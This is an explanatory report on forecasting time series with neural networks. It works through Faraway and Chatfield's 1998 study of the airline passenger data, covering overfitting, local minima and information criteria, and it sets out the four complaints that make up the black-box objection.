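# Neural networks as forecasters and the black-box objection

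## How a neural network forecasts, and what the black-box objection says

Forecasts of sales, exchange rates or electricity demand usually start from past values of the quantity itself. A neural network is one way to turn those values into a forecast. It is a formula built from many simple non-linear units, and a computer adjusts the numbers in the formula, called weights, until the formula closely reproduces the past data. Neural networks became popular with forecasters in the 1990s. *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* (1998), a survey of the field, described a surge of research over the previous decade but also reported that researchers still did not know which factors made the networks forecast well or badly.

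Statisticians and practitioners complained early on that such a network is a black box. Anyone can see the inputs and outputs, but nobody can explain in terms a user understands how the network gets from one to the other. This complaint combines several objections, which are easier to separate after seeing a network produce an actual forecast.

### Series, lags, fitting and testing

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing at regular intervals. A common example is the monthly number of international airline passengers, in thousands, from January 1949 to December 1960. R Documentation's *Monthly Airline Passenger Numbers 1949-1960* calls it the classic airline data and takes it from a textbook by the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins and a later co-author. The numbers rise over the twelve years and peak each summer.

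A lag is an earlier value of the series that a model uses as an input. For a forecast of January 1960, lag 1 is December 1959 and lag 12 is January 1959. Monthly models often include lag 12 because it carries information about the season.

An analyst fits a model by choosing its numbers so that it matches past data, then tests it by measuring how well it forecasts data that were not used in the fitting. With the airline series, an analyst might fit the model on the first 132 months (the training set) and hold back the final twelve (the test set). Accuracy on the held-back months is called out-of-sample accuracy, and it is the kind that matters for forecasting. In the course slides *Forecasting in R*, Hyndman states that the test set must not be used in any way to calculate the forecasts. An analyst who tries twenty models and keeps the one that does best on the test set has broken this rule,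 and needs a third period of data to get an unbiased measure of accuracy.

These precautions guard against overfitting. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit one-off events in the past, such as a strike one March or a fare war one autumn, along with the recurring patterns. It then matches the training set very closely but forecasts less accurately.

### The methods that networks had to beat

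OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, lists ARIMA, or the Box-Jenkins model, as one of the two most widely used approaches to forecasting. ARIMA usually works on changes in the series rather than the raw values, and it forecasts the next change as a weighted sum of past changes and past forecast errors. For the airline data, the standard version takes logarithms first so that it works with percentage growth. Leaving aside its corrections for recent errors, the model takes the figure for the same month last year and raises it by the growth over the latest twelve months. January 1959 had 360,000 passengers, and traffic grew from 337,000 in December 1958 to 405,000 in December 1959, or 20 percent. The forecast for January 1960 is therefore about 433,000, compared with an actual figure of 417,000.

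Exponential smoothing is simpler still. Each new forecast is the old forecast plus a fixed fraction of the latest error. In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, the old forecast is 128, the observed value is 133 and the fraction is 0.3, so the new forecast is 128 + 0.3 × 5 = 129.5. Extended versions, the best known being Holt-Winters, do the same for a trend and a seasonal pattern. According to *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the method's history, the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems in the 1950s because it needed less stored data than moving averages.

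Both methods have few adjustable numbers, and each of those numbers has a job that a forecaster can describe.

### The formula

The usual forecasting network of the 1990s had one hidden layer, a single row of units called hidden neurons between the inputs and the output. *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (1998), by the statisticians Faraway and Chatfield, sets out the two-stage formula for such a network for readers who have never used one, and compares a range of these networks with older methods.

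Each hidden neuron first forms a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

s = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the lagged values and the w's and a are weights. The neuron then passes s through a curved function, commonly the logistic function:

z = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A large negative sum gives a value near 0, a sum of zero gives exactly 0.5 and a large positive sum gives a value near 1. The function rises in an S shape, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Without this curve, the network would be equivalent to an ordinary linear equation.

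At the second stage the forecast is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, plus one more constant:

forecast = b + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

The network does not apply a logistic function to its output. If it did, every forecast would lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst would have to rescale the passenger numbers to that range.

Counting the weights is easy. Every hidden neuron has one weight per input, one constant, and one weight on its connection to the output. The output adds a constant. So the number of weights is

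p = (inputs + 2) × (hidden neurons) + 1

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has (2 + 2) × 2 + 1 = 9 weights. With the thirteen most recent months as inputs and four hidden neurons, it has 61. The airline training set has only 119 usable months for fitting them, because the first thirteen serve only as inputs. That is about two observations per weight, so overfitting is a clear danger.

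### How the weights get their values

The computer picks the weights by least squares. For each month in the training set, it squares the difference between the network's forecast and the true value. Fitting the network means finding weights that make the sum of these squares, S, small.

No formula gives those weights directly, so the program begins with random ones and improves them step by step. At each step it calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower S, and how steeply. Back-propagation computes these slopes. For a single month, where the error is the forecast minus the true value, the slope for a weight v between a neuron and the output is 2 × error × z. The slope for a weight w between an input x and that neuron is 2 × error × v × z(1 − z) × x. The name comes from this second expression, which carries the error back through v and the logistic function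 to w. The program adds the slopes over all the months, shifts the weights in a direction that lowers S, and repeats the process. Faraway and Chatfield warn that even the better procedures may take several hundred rounds.

The algorithms that fit a network's weights may stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves, though a quite different set might fit better. The common precaution is to repeat the fit from many different random starting weights. Faraway and Chatfield ran the fit in their printed example 50 times and kept the best result. The current forecasting package fable, for the statistical language R, still fits one-layer networks like this, but by default it fits 20 from different random starts and averages their forecasts.

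### One forecast by hand

In an appendix Faraway and Chatfield print all nine weights of a network for the airline data. Its inputs are lags 1 and 12, it has two hidden neurons, and the data are in hundreds of thousands (the published thousands divided by 100). These are the weights, with the two neurons labelled A and B:

| | Constant | Weight on lag 1 | Weight on lag 12 | Weight to the output |
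|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | −0.10 | 1.26 | −1.31 | −15.60 |
| Neuron B | −0.10 | 0.66 | −0.55 | 31.27 |
| Output | −7.43 | | | |

The first month after the training set is January 1960. The copy of the series in the data archive mldata (2005) gives 405 for December 1959 and 360 for January 1959, so the two inputs are 4.05 and 3.60.

Neuron A's sum is −0.10 + 1.26 × 4.05 − 1.31 × 3.60 = 0.287, and the logistic function turns it into 0.571.

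Neuron B's sum is −0.10 + 0.66 × 4.05 − 0.55 × 3.60 = 0.593, which becomes 0.644.

The forecast is −7.43 − 15.60 × 0.571 + 31.27 × 0.644, or about 3.80. That means 380,000 passengers.

The paper's program printed 3.997 for the same month, and the archive's figure for January 1960 is 417, or 4.17. So the program fell short by about 17,000 passengers and the hand calculation by about 37,000. The two forecasts differ because the printed weights have only two decimals, and the output weights magnify the rounding errors. If neuron B's weight on lag 1 were 0.664, it would still print as 0.66, but the forecast would rise by 0.12. Rounding in all nine weights together could move the result by as much as 0.49, more than enough to explain the gap of 0.20 between the two forecasts. The February forecast supports this explanation. For that month the program uses its own January forecast as lag 1, and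 the rounded weights give 3.62 where the program printed 3.804, a shortfall of nearly the same size.

Every step of this calculation is visible and easy to check. But if an airline manager asks why the forecast is 400,000 and not 430,000, the truthful answer is that neuron A came to 0.571 and is multiplied by −15.60, while neuron B came to 0.644 and is multiplied by 31.27. The manager can't use that answer, because neither neuron stands for anything like "season" or "growth". Both neurons' sums rise when last month was busy and fall when the same month last year was busy, but the output subtracts A and adds B. A busier January 1959 therefore raises the forecast through A and lowers it through B. With 10,000 more passengers in that month, A would raise the forecast by about 50,000 and B would lower it by about 40,000, for a net rise of roughly 11,000.

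That last figure does look like the beginning of a reason. Adding 10,000 passengers to December 1959 instead hardly changes the forecast, so the manager could be told that the network mostly follows last January. But this explanation comes from experimenting with the formula, since the weights do not show it, and it holds only near the values tried. If a strike had cut December's traffic to 200,000, the same nine weights would give a January forecast of about 110,000, which is too far below both inputs for rounding to explain. The one-sentence version of the Box-Jenkins model gives 214,000.

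A network with nine weights is also very small. A worked example in *Neural Networks for Time Series*, a present-day course text, averages 20 networks, each with 16 inputs and 8 hidden neurons. Each network has (16 + 2) × 8 + 1 = 145 weights, so each forecast depends on 2,900 fitted numbers.

### Four complaints under one name

Towell and Shavlik, two computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin who trained networks to recognise stretches of DNA, described the problem early. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, they wrote that it is all but impossible to determine why a trained network makes a particular decision, and that without explanations it is hard to be confident that a network is reliable on a real problem. They added that what a network has learned is difficult to transfer to related problems. Two years later, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based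 Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) used the words "black box" and compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, which announced a wonderful discovery without including it.

Their networks sorted examples into classes, but the argument applies to forecasting with little change. It also combines several complaints that can apply separately. The division into four below is this report's own.

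One major criticism of neural networks, reported by Faraway and Chatfield, is that the forecasts may be satisfactory but teach the analyst little about the structure of the series. Fitting the Box-Jenkins model to the airline data shows the analyst that the summer peak grows in proportion to the traffic, whereas fitting the nine-weight network gives only the values of the weights. Accurate forecasts don't answer this criticism, because a critic can accept that they are accurate and still have learned nothing about air travel.

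A second complaint, which Towell and Shavlik raised as a worry about reliability, is that nobody can foresee the model's failures. In the imaginary strike example, an analyst could not tell from the two output weights that the network would make that forecast, and would find out only by thinking to try it. Faraway and Chatfield add that the network has no description of its own error term, so there is no obvious way to attach a range to its forecast, as a statistician would with a Box-Jenkins model. Test results do help here, but only for conditions resembling the test period, so results from twelve ordinary months are very little guide to the month after a strike.

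The third complaint is that the forecaster cannot defend the forecast to the people who must act on it. A planner who leases aircraft because of a forecast has to justify the lease to somebody. Duke University's *How to choose forecasting models*, a guide for students, says that users of automatic software remain responsible for the model it selects and should be able to explain the model's logic to others. If others do not understand a model, the guide says, they may not use it, "and perhaps they shouldn't". This complaint is separate from the worry about failures, because a plausible but false explanation would satisfy a board of directors without making the forecast safer.

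Finally, critics complain that experts cannot use what they know to check or correct the model. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task* lists the accumulated expertise of the people who collect the data and use the forecasts as one of the two kinds of information that forecasting always needs. A planner who knows that a new route opens in January can change an assumption of 20 percent growth to 25 percent, but a network has no weight that she can change in the same way. She can still add passengers to the final figure by hand, but she cannot tell how much of the growth the network has already allowed for. There is some evidence that questioning a model's assumptions helps. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites work by Bretschneider and colleagues, who found that American states with a formal process for this forecast their revenues more accurately. This is only a correlation,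 and those states may be better at forecasting for other reasons. Some promoters of networks saw the reduced need for expertise as an advantage. Faraway and Chatfield quote one who wrote in 1993 that people with little knowledge of forecasting or of networks could produce reasonable forecasts quickly, and they call this potentially dangerous.

The opposing view, which the statistician Leo Breiman defended in 2001, is that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, whatever produced it. On this view, a good record on withheld data is the best reason to rely on a model, and a model's readability does not make up for worse forecasts.

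## The airline passenger study of 1998

Anyone who judges a network by accuracy alone needs to see that it forecasts withheld data well. Faraway and Chatfield tried to find out whether an ordinary statistician could achieve this with the airline series. They had in mind a claim by Hoptroff (1993), who recommended networks in *The principles and practice of time series forecasting and business modelling* for their ease of use, plausible extrapolations and robustness to noise and insufficient data. Hoptroff trained as a physicist and has founded forecasting software start-ups, according to 6GWorld's *Richard Hoptroff*. He promised that people with little knowledge of the subject could get reasonable forecasts by letting a computer run the whole process.

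Harvey and Toulson (1994), in *Review of '4Thought'*, tested a commercial, menu-driven neural network package for business users. Its manual did not relate networks to standard statistical methods, and they called the claims in its publicity "totally unsubstantiated", though another reviewer strongly recommended the package. Faraway and Chatfield avoided commercial packages, partly because of the price. They used free public functions for the statistics package S-PLUS, as they thought an applied statistician trying networks for the first time would.

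### The test

They fitted each model to the 132 months up to December 1959 and forecast the twelve months of 1960 in two ways. For the multistep forecasts, they used only the data up to December 1959 and fed each forecast back into the model as the lag 1 value for the next month. For the one-step forecasts, they gave the model each month's true figure before it forecast the next month, without refitting the weights.

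The series was a fair test for neural networks because its summer peak grows in proportion to the overall level, which is a non-linear pattern. Box-Jenkins users handle this pattern by taking logarithms, but statisticians had argued over when that step is justified. If a network could work on the raw figures, forecasters would not have to decide whether to take logarithms. The two authors also wanted to try to repeat some promising results that computer scientists had reported for the same series.

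Their first attempts failed for numerical reasons. By default, the software applied a logistic function to the output, which gave ridiculous forecasts. The random starting weights were also out of scale with passenger numbers in the hundreds, and the fitting did not converge sensibly until they divided the data by 100. Dividing by 1,000 caused trouble again. The only general advice they could offer on scaling was to use trial and error, even though the method was supposed to need no expertise.

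### Seven solutions for one small network

Fitting the nine-weight network with lags 1 and 12 and two hidden neurons from different random starts led to seven distinct local minima. The sum of squared errors on the training data, S, ranged from 2.30 to 2.51, and the multistep error on 1960 ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. (Both are sums of squares, with passengers counted in units of 100,000.) The fifth-best fit to the training data had the lowest multistep error. Faraway and Chatfield therefore fitted every later network at least 50 times, but warned that even this does not guarantee the best possible weights.

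They printed the weights for two of the seven solutions:

| Solution | Neuron | Constant | Weight on lag 1 | Weight on lag 12 | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-best fit (output constant −4.62) | A | −27.61 | 4.19 | 4.62 | −0.14 |
| | B | −0.86 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 16.10 |
| Seventh-best fit (output constant −1.40) | A | −4.71 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 6.73 |
| | B | −0.93 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 5.32 |

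In the fifth-best fit, neuron B produces nearly all of the forecast. Neuron A acts as a switch, subtracting 14,000 passengers once traffic passes roughly 300,000 a month. In the seventh-best fit, the two neurons have similar weights to the output, and neither acts as a switch. Someone who tried to explain air travel from these weights would reach a different explanation from each fit.

Yet the forecasts hardly differ. Given the same two inputs as the hand-worked forecast, the fifth-best fit gives 397,000 for January 1960 and the seventh-best gives 396,000, subject to rounding in the printed weights. The network in the paper's appendix gave 400,000. The solutions also respond similarly to changes in the inputs. Another 10,000 passengers in January 1959 would raise the forecast by about 9,000 in both fits in the table and by about 11,000 in the appendix network. The forecast's response to the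 inputs is therefore stable enough to be worth explaining, but the weights are a poor guide to it.

Faraway and Chatfield later posted a rerun of the appendix example in R on the study's web page. The neurons were in the opposite order, which makes no difference to the formula. The weights to the output changed from 31.27 to 49.62 and from −15.60 to −28.34, and S fell from 2.310 to 2.302. None of the twelve forecasts changed by more than about 4,000 passengers.

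They compared this instability to a regression with nearly duplicate inputs, where large changes in the coefficients cancel out. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, found a similar problem in a much simpler case. They simulated series of 1,000 values from a network with one lag, one hidden neuron and a direct linear connection, so they knew the true weights. When they fitted the same network to the simulated data, the program often failed to converge, even when they started it at the true weights, and some runs that did converge gave weights near 100 or −100. They pointed to cases in which the neuron's curve bends at values the series hardly ever reaches. All the observations then fall on a nearly straight stretch of the curve and contain very little information about where it bends. The airline data had much the same property.

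Software makers treat the problem as routine. In *SANN Example 3*, which applies a network to the same airline series, TIBCO warns that results may differ slightly from run to run because the fitting often ends in a different local minimum.

### Close fits and bad forecasts

Faraway and Chatfield compared thirteen networks on the raw data with the Box-Jenkins model. The table below shows nine of the networks and a linear regression they tried later.

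| Model | Hidden neurons | Fitted numbers | S (training fit) | AIC | BIC | Multistep error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1 to 4 | 2 | 13 | 7.74 | −333 | −283 | 58.52 | 1.03 |
| Network, lags 1 to 13 | 2 | 31 | 0.73 | −545 | −428 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Network, lags 1 to 13 | 4 | 61 | 0.26 | −605 | −375 | 4.12 | 1.12 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 | 2 | 9 | 2.30 | −456 | −422 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
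| Network, lags 1, 2, 12 | 2 | 11 | 2.17 | −459 | −418 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Network, lags 1, 2, 12 | 4 | 21 | 1.91 | −455 | −375 | 6.82 | 1.03 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13 | 1 | 6 | 1.18 | −537 | −514 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Network, lags 1, 12, 13 | 2 | 11 | 1.03 | −543 | −501 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Network, lags 1, 2, 12, 13 | 2 | 13 | 0.99 | −543 | −494 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12, 13 | none | 4 | 1.18 | −541 | −526 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
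| Box-Jenkins | none | 2 | 1.08 | −556 | −546 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Dividing an error by twelve and taking the square root gives the typical difference between a monthly forecast and the actual number of passengers. For the Box-Jenkins model's multistep forecasts, this is about 18,000 passengers, in a year that averaged 476,000 a month.

Someone with no training in time series might try the network with lags 1 to 4. It has no input from the same month of the previous year, and its multistep forecasts typically miss by about 221,000. Someone who knows that the data are seasonal might include every lag up to 13. With four hidden neurons, this gives the 61-weight network, which overfits. It fits the training data far better than any other model in the study (S = 0.26) but misses by about 59,000 a month in 1960. A user who had only the training fit would have picked this network.

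The networks with lags 1, 2 and 12 are more disturbing, because the inputs are sensible. With two hidden neurons, the multistep error is 0.34, slightly better than the Box-Jenkins model. With four, it is 6.82, and the typical miss rises from 17,000 passengers to 75,000. Faraway and Chatfield plotted the forecasts of both networks along a line through the inputs where most of the data lie. The four-neuron network's curve fitted the middle of the range more closely, but this pulled it too low at high values. The forecasts for 1960 depended on those high values because traffic was still growing. An analyst could not have found the fault from the training data or a glance at the 21 weights. The plot showed it, but the analyst needed to know that the right-hand end mattered most.

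A network that includes lags 1 and 12 and has few hidden neurons forecasts these twelve months about as well as the standard model. Faraway and Chatfield found such a network by using lags that had worked in Box-Jenkins models of the same series, and they knew of no general way to choose lags without that kind of knowledge.

As the authors had hoped, the network with lags 1, 12 and 13 and two neurons fitted about equally well with or without logarithms, whereas the Box-Jenkins model's multistep error rose by 34 percent without them. But more preparation of the data did not make the networks better. The authors also took logarithms and then removed the trend and the season by differencing, as a Box-Jenkins user would, before fitting a network to what was left. Its multistep error was 4.35, compared with 2.16 for raising last year's figure by the latest annual growth, a method with no fitted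 parameters.

### Why the AIC favoured the wrong network

An analyst at the end of 1959 could not have consulted the results for 1960. Statisticians in this position often use an information criterion, a score that combines the training fit with a penalty for each fitted number. The lowest score wins. The study used two of them:

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p + p ln n

AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. In the formulas, n is the number of observations available for fitting, p is the number of fitted parameters and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the rest is the penalty. With 119 observations, each weight adds 2 to the AIC penalty and about 5.8 to the BIC penalty. An extra weight therefore has to reduce S by 1.7 percent to lower the AIC, and by 4.7 percent to lower the BIC.

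Because of this difference, the 61-weight network beats the Box-Jenkins model on the AIC but not on the BIC. Its fit term is about −727, against −560 for the Box-Jenkins model, an advantage of 167 points, but it has 59 more fitted numbers. The AIC penalty for these is 118 points, which leaves the network 49 points ahead, with the best AIC in the table. The BIC penalty is about 341 points, which leaves it about 174 points behind.

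The AIC's penalty is an approximation that works well when there are many observations for each fitted weight, and here there were about two. A corrected version adds 2(p + 1)(p + 2)/(n − p − 2), which is about 140 points for 61 weights but only 3 for 11 weights. The corrected AIC is lowest for the network with lags 1, 12 and 13 and two hidden neurons, whose multistep error is 0.33. Faraway and Chatfield recommended the BIC, which is lowest for the network with the same lags and one hidden neuron.

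This result complicates the study's case against automatic forecasting. A program that fitted all thirteen networks and kept the one with the lowest BIC would have produced good forecasts for 1960 without anyone examining the weights. The program would still have needed a sensible list of lags to try, and the BIC is not a reliable guide to accuracy. The network with the lowest one-step error, 0.29, ranks eighth of the thirteen on BIC. Adding lag 13 roughly halves S, which lowers the BIC considerably, but it did not noticeably improve the forecasts for 1960.

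### Moving the start back six months

Faraway and Chatfield then repeated the exercise with a test period of 18 months, fitting the models to the first 126 observations. The Box-Jenkins model's multistep error was 0.61, a typical miss of 18,000 passengers, the same as before. The best network's error was 1.33, or 27,000 passengers. The network with the lowest BIC again had lags 1, 12 and 13 and a single neuron, but its error was now 2.59, or 38,000 passengers. The automatic program described in the previous paragraph would therefore have gone from one of the best forecasts to one with a typical miss more than twice that of the Box-Jenkins model.

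The network with lags 1, 2, 12 and 13 and two hidden neurons deteriorated much more. Its multistep error rose from 0.37 in the first test to 18.10, and its typical error rose from 18,000 passengers to 100,000. Removing six observations and starting from a different point in the season was enough to cause this. Part of the general decline comes from forecasting more than a year ahead, where a network must use its own forecasts for lag 12 as well as lag 1. The Box-Jenkins model forecast over the same distance, though, and did not deteriorate. One-step errors were close, at 0.47 for the Box-Jenkins model and 0.60 for the best network, so the networks' weakness on this series was mostly in forecasting far ahead from their own earlier forecasts.

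### Looking inside

After documenting these failures, Faraway and Chatfield considered the complaint that analysts learn nothing about the data from neural networks. They tried several ways of finding out what the networks had learned.

They had already tried reading the weights. In the network with lags 1 to 13 and two neurons, one neuron has a weight of 16.04 to the output. Its input weights are 0.26, 0.21 and −0.20 on lags 1, 12 and 13, and no larger than 0.09 on lags 2 to 11. This is a helpful hint to drop those ten lags, but it depends on ignoring the other neuron because its weight to the output is only −0.90. That neuron has weights of up to 4.27 on the same ten lags, and a neuron with that output weight can still move a forecast by up to 90,000 passengers. They suspected that the airline series was a lucky case, since weights had been less helpful with a second series they analysed.

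Plotting the forecasts worked better. With two inputs, lag 1 and lag 12, the forecasts form a surface. The nine-weight network's surface is curved overall but close to a tilted plane over the diagonal strip where nearly all the data lie. The full surface can't be drawn for four inputs, so the authors plotted forecasts along the direction in which the inputs vary most, and then along parallel lines to either side. These plots were also nearly straight. The neurons were operating in the nearly straight middle of the logistic function, as both neurons did in the hand-worked forecast.

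They checked the finding with two statistical methods that don't use a network. A generalized additive model forecasts with a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

forecast = f₁(lag 1) + f₂(lag 2) + f₁₂(lag 12) + f₁₃(lag 13)

The data determine the shape of each curve, and the analyst can plot all four. The curve for lag 2 was indistinguishable from a flat line at zero, so the analyst could drop that input. The other three were nearly straight. The method can also find non-linear relationships. When applied to yearly sunspot numbers, which nearly everyone agrees are non-linear, it produced curves that looked like two straight lines with a bend in the middle. Seeing that bend helps the analyst decide which kind of model to try next.

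Projection pursuit regression is closer to a network. It forms weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a curve and adds up the results, but it estimates the shape of each curve from the data, whereas a network uses a fixed logistic function. For the airline series, one curve was enough, and it was almost a straight line. The weights in its sum were 0.504 on lag 1, −0.008 on lag 2, 0.681 on lag 12 and −0.531 on lag 13, so here too lag 2 had almost no effect.

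If everything is nearly straight, an ordinary linear regression ought to do the job. Faraway and Chatfield fitted one, with the data in hundreds of thousands:

forecast = 0.0322 + 0.7824 × lag 1 + 1.0720 × lag 12 − 0.8394 × lag 13

For January 1960 the inputs are 4.05, 3.60 and 3.37, and the forecast is 4.23, or 423,000 passengers. The true figure was 417,000. Over the whole year the regression's multistep error was 0.32, lower than any network's. Its one-step error was 0.51, higher than the Box-Jenkins model's (0.43) and much higher than those of the best networks.

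The airline manager can use this equation, unlike the values of the two neurons. It starts with the passenger count for the same month last year, adds a small amount, and then adds nearly four-fifths of the rise over the latest twelve months. She can also see in advance that for every 10,000 passengers lost to a strike in December, the January forecast falls by about 7,800. She may well think this reduction is too large for a temporary strike and correct the forecast.

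The authors wrote that the regression had the smallest BIC yet seen. Its BIC of −526 is lower than that of any of the thirteen networks fitted to the raw data, but their own table gives the Box-Jenkins model −546. (Their formula gives −548, so the printed figure may be a slip.) A network fitted to logged data with the trend and season removed had also reached −550, although this rises to −468 if one counts the 14 numbers needed to remove them. The regression's result is still striking because it uses four numbers and fits as well, to two decimals, as the one-neuron network with the same lags, which uses six. The curve in that network therefore added almost nothing to the fit.

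Looking inside the network was useful because it showed that this series did not need one. This answers the complaint that people learn nothing from the model, but only because the relation was simple enough for a person to understand once it had been drawn.

Methods for measuring which inputs a network depends on have improved since. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replace one lag at a time with a value predicted from the other lags and record how much the squared forecast error grows. Replacing a lag that adds no information of its own barely changes the error. They tested this with a two-hidden-layer network on a simulated series in which lags 1 and 3 mattered and lag 2 had no direct effect, and lags 1 and 3 scored clearly highest. The method avoids relying on the unstable weights because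 it uses only the forecasts. However, it measures each lag's average importance over the test data, and an average would not have exposed the downward bend that ruined the four-neuron network.

### No range around the forecast

A planner usually wants a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true figure with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Faraway and Chatfield saw no obvious way to compute one for a network, because networks did not include a description of the error.

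A network's formula does not rule out giving a range around each forecast. Thielbar and Dickey add a normally distributed random error to theirs. It is harder to know how large the error is. The obvious estimate comes from the training fit, and for the 61-weight network it is 6,700 passengers. A range of twice that would extend 13,400 either side of the forecast. The network's typical one-step miss in 1960 was about 31,000, so the range would have been misleadingly narrow. The Box-Jenkins model has the same problem, with an estimated error of 9,500 and a typical one-step miss of 19,000. Faraway and Chatfield say that such overoptimism is common in forecasting, especially when an analyst picks the best of many models and then treats it as the true one. Networks give the analyst more models to pick from, and adding hidden neurons always seems to help.

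### How much two short series can show

The airline study compares models over one year, from one starting month, and then over a slightly longer period that includes the same year. The gap between 0.32 for the regression and 0.39 for the Box-Jenkins model amounts to less than 2,000 passengers a month, which is too small to rank the methods on. The large failures are better evidence, because they show that a careful analyst who restarts every fit 50 times can still get very poor results, though they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

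The second series, a set of sales figures, was even shorter. Chatfield and Faraway (1996), in *Prévision des ventes avec les réseaux de neurones*, fitted networks to it with the same precautions and still found the forecasts disappointing, perhaps because there were so few data. They said that two series give little insight into how well networks forecast in general. Networks also had little to gain on either series, because extra flexibility has drawbacks and almost no benefit when the data are few and the relation is nearly linear. The opposite might be true for a long non-linear series.

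They expected computer scientists to object that they had tried only the plainest kind of network, without direct connections from input to output, additional hidden layers or feedback connections. They answered that a more versatile network can go wrong in more ways, and that modelling a series this short already involves more than enough choices. That seems right for extra layers. It is less convincing for regularization, another omission, which they mention only in passing. Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to S during fitting, to prevent the kind of overfitting that ruined their larger networks. The 61-weight network is therefore good evidence against careless use, but weaker evidence against what a skilled network modeller could have done in 1998.

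Some researchers replied using the same data. Kihoro, Otieno and Wafula (2004), in *Seasonal time series forecasting*, added two other series, followed the 1998 paper's suggestions and concluded that networks were "not as bad" as it had suggested. They also proposed a rule for choosing lags by their contribution to the model, the step Faraway and Chatfield had been unable to automate. *PSO based Neural Networks vs. Traditional Statistical Models for Seasonal Time Series* (2013) reports a rerun with the same 132 months for fitting and twelve for testing, in which the networks' errors were notably smaller than those of the traditional models. The airline network in that comparison had twelve inputs, twelve outputs and one hidden neuron. Its designers had therefore built the season into it and kept it small, much as the 1998 paper advised. By then, though, the figures for 1960 had been in print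 for decades and other forecasters had published their errors on them, so forecasting that year was no longer much of a test.

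## Tests against standard methods, 1990 to 2000

Two short series were too few to show whether neural networks forecast well in general, but other researchers had been running larger tests since 1990. Their results matter for the black-box objection because a forecaster might accept a model she can't explain if it forecasts clearly better than the ones she can. Chatfield (1993) asked in the subtitle of *Neural networks*, an editorial in the International Journal of Forecasting, whether networks were a breakthrough or a passing fad. In *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making*, Hill, Marquez, O'Connor and colleagues (1994) wrote that some authors wanted networks to replace statistical models, while others worried that networks were oversold. Hill and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons and found the two kinds of model about equally accurate.

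Anyone who has to explain her forecasts is better off with a standard method than with a neural network that is only equally accurate, because the network is harder to explain. The case for networks therefore depended on finding series that they forecast more accurately.

### Seventy-five series and a draw

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of what became known as the M-Competition, in which many methods forecast the same series and the organisers scored them on withheld values. Armstrong and Lusk (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, count 21 methods, all of which used only a series' own past values and most of which were tried on 1,001 economic series. Later researchers could easily run a new method on the same series and compare its forecasts with those specialists had already made.

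Box-Jenkins modelling was laborious, so the competition applied it to only 111 of the series, taking every ninth one from number 4. Sharda and Patil (1990) tested neural networks on 75 of these. *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts* (Patil, 1990), a master's thesis at Oklahoma State University, describes their method. They picked the 75 after two other authors had judged several of the 111 unsuitable for Box-Jenkins, which probably favoured Box-Jenkins in the comparison. Their networks had 24 inputs for monthly series, 8 for quarterly and 2 for annual, with as many hidden neurons as inputs. A monthly network therefore had (24 + 2) × 24 + 1 = 625 weights. Sharda and Patil compared the networks with AUTOBOX, a program that chooses and fits a Box-Jenkins model automatically.

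They held back the last 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years of each series and made one-step forecasts. For accuracy they used the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = (100 / k) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

Here k is the number of forecasts. The hand-worked Box-Jenkins forecast for January 1960 was 433,000 passengers and the true figure was 417,000, so the error is 16/417, or 3.8 percent. Because the errors are percentages, a researcher can average them across series measured in tonnes, dollars and people.

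On average the networks forecast about as well as AUTOBOX, which gave forecasters no reason to switch. Still, this accuracy is better than one might expect from a network with 625 weights trained on a short monthly series.

Tang, de Almeida and Fishwick (1990) compared networks with Box-Jenkins models on three series, and Tang and Fishwick (1993), in *Feedforward Neural Nets as Models for Time Series Forecasting*, extended the comparison to 16. The methods did equally well on series with long memory, where values from far back still help to forecast the series. The networks did better on series with short memory, where only the recent past helps. This result would be useful if it held up, because a forecaster can estimate the memory of a series before choosing a method. But with 16 series split into two groups, at least one group had eight or fewer.

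Tang and Fishwick also suggested that networks might be better at forecasting far ahead, since it is easy to give a network one output for each future period. Such a network does not have to use its own forecasts as inputs, the practice that caused errors in Faraway and Chatfield's airline networks.

### What a full set of tables shows

Patil then fitted networks to all of the 111 series that were long enough, forecasting up to 18 months ahead. He reached much the same conclusion as Tang's group, with Box-Jenkins slightly more accurate for short-term forecasts of long-memory series. His thesis is more useful than most papers of the time because he printed the error for every series, so readers can see how much the averages depended on his choices.

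His one-step forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 percent on 13 annual series, 10.4 percent on 20 quarterly series and 12.1 percent on 59 monthly series. Some series are smoother than others, so these figures do not show that networks suit annual data best. Four of the 20 quarterly series account for 59 percent of the total quarterly error, while half of the 20 have errors below 4 percent, so a few difficult series largely decide any comparison based on average MAPE.

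For the monthly series he tried four sizes of network, all with the latest twelve months as inputs:

| Hidden neurons | Weights | Average one-step MAPE, 59 series |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85 | 14.9 |
| 12 | 169 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 225 | 19.6 |
| 24 | 337 | 21.1 |

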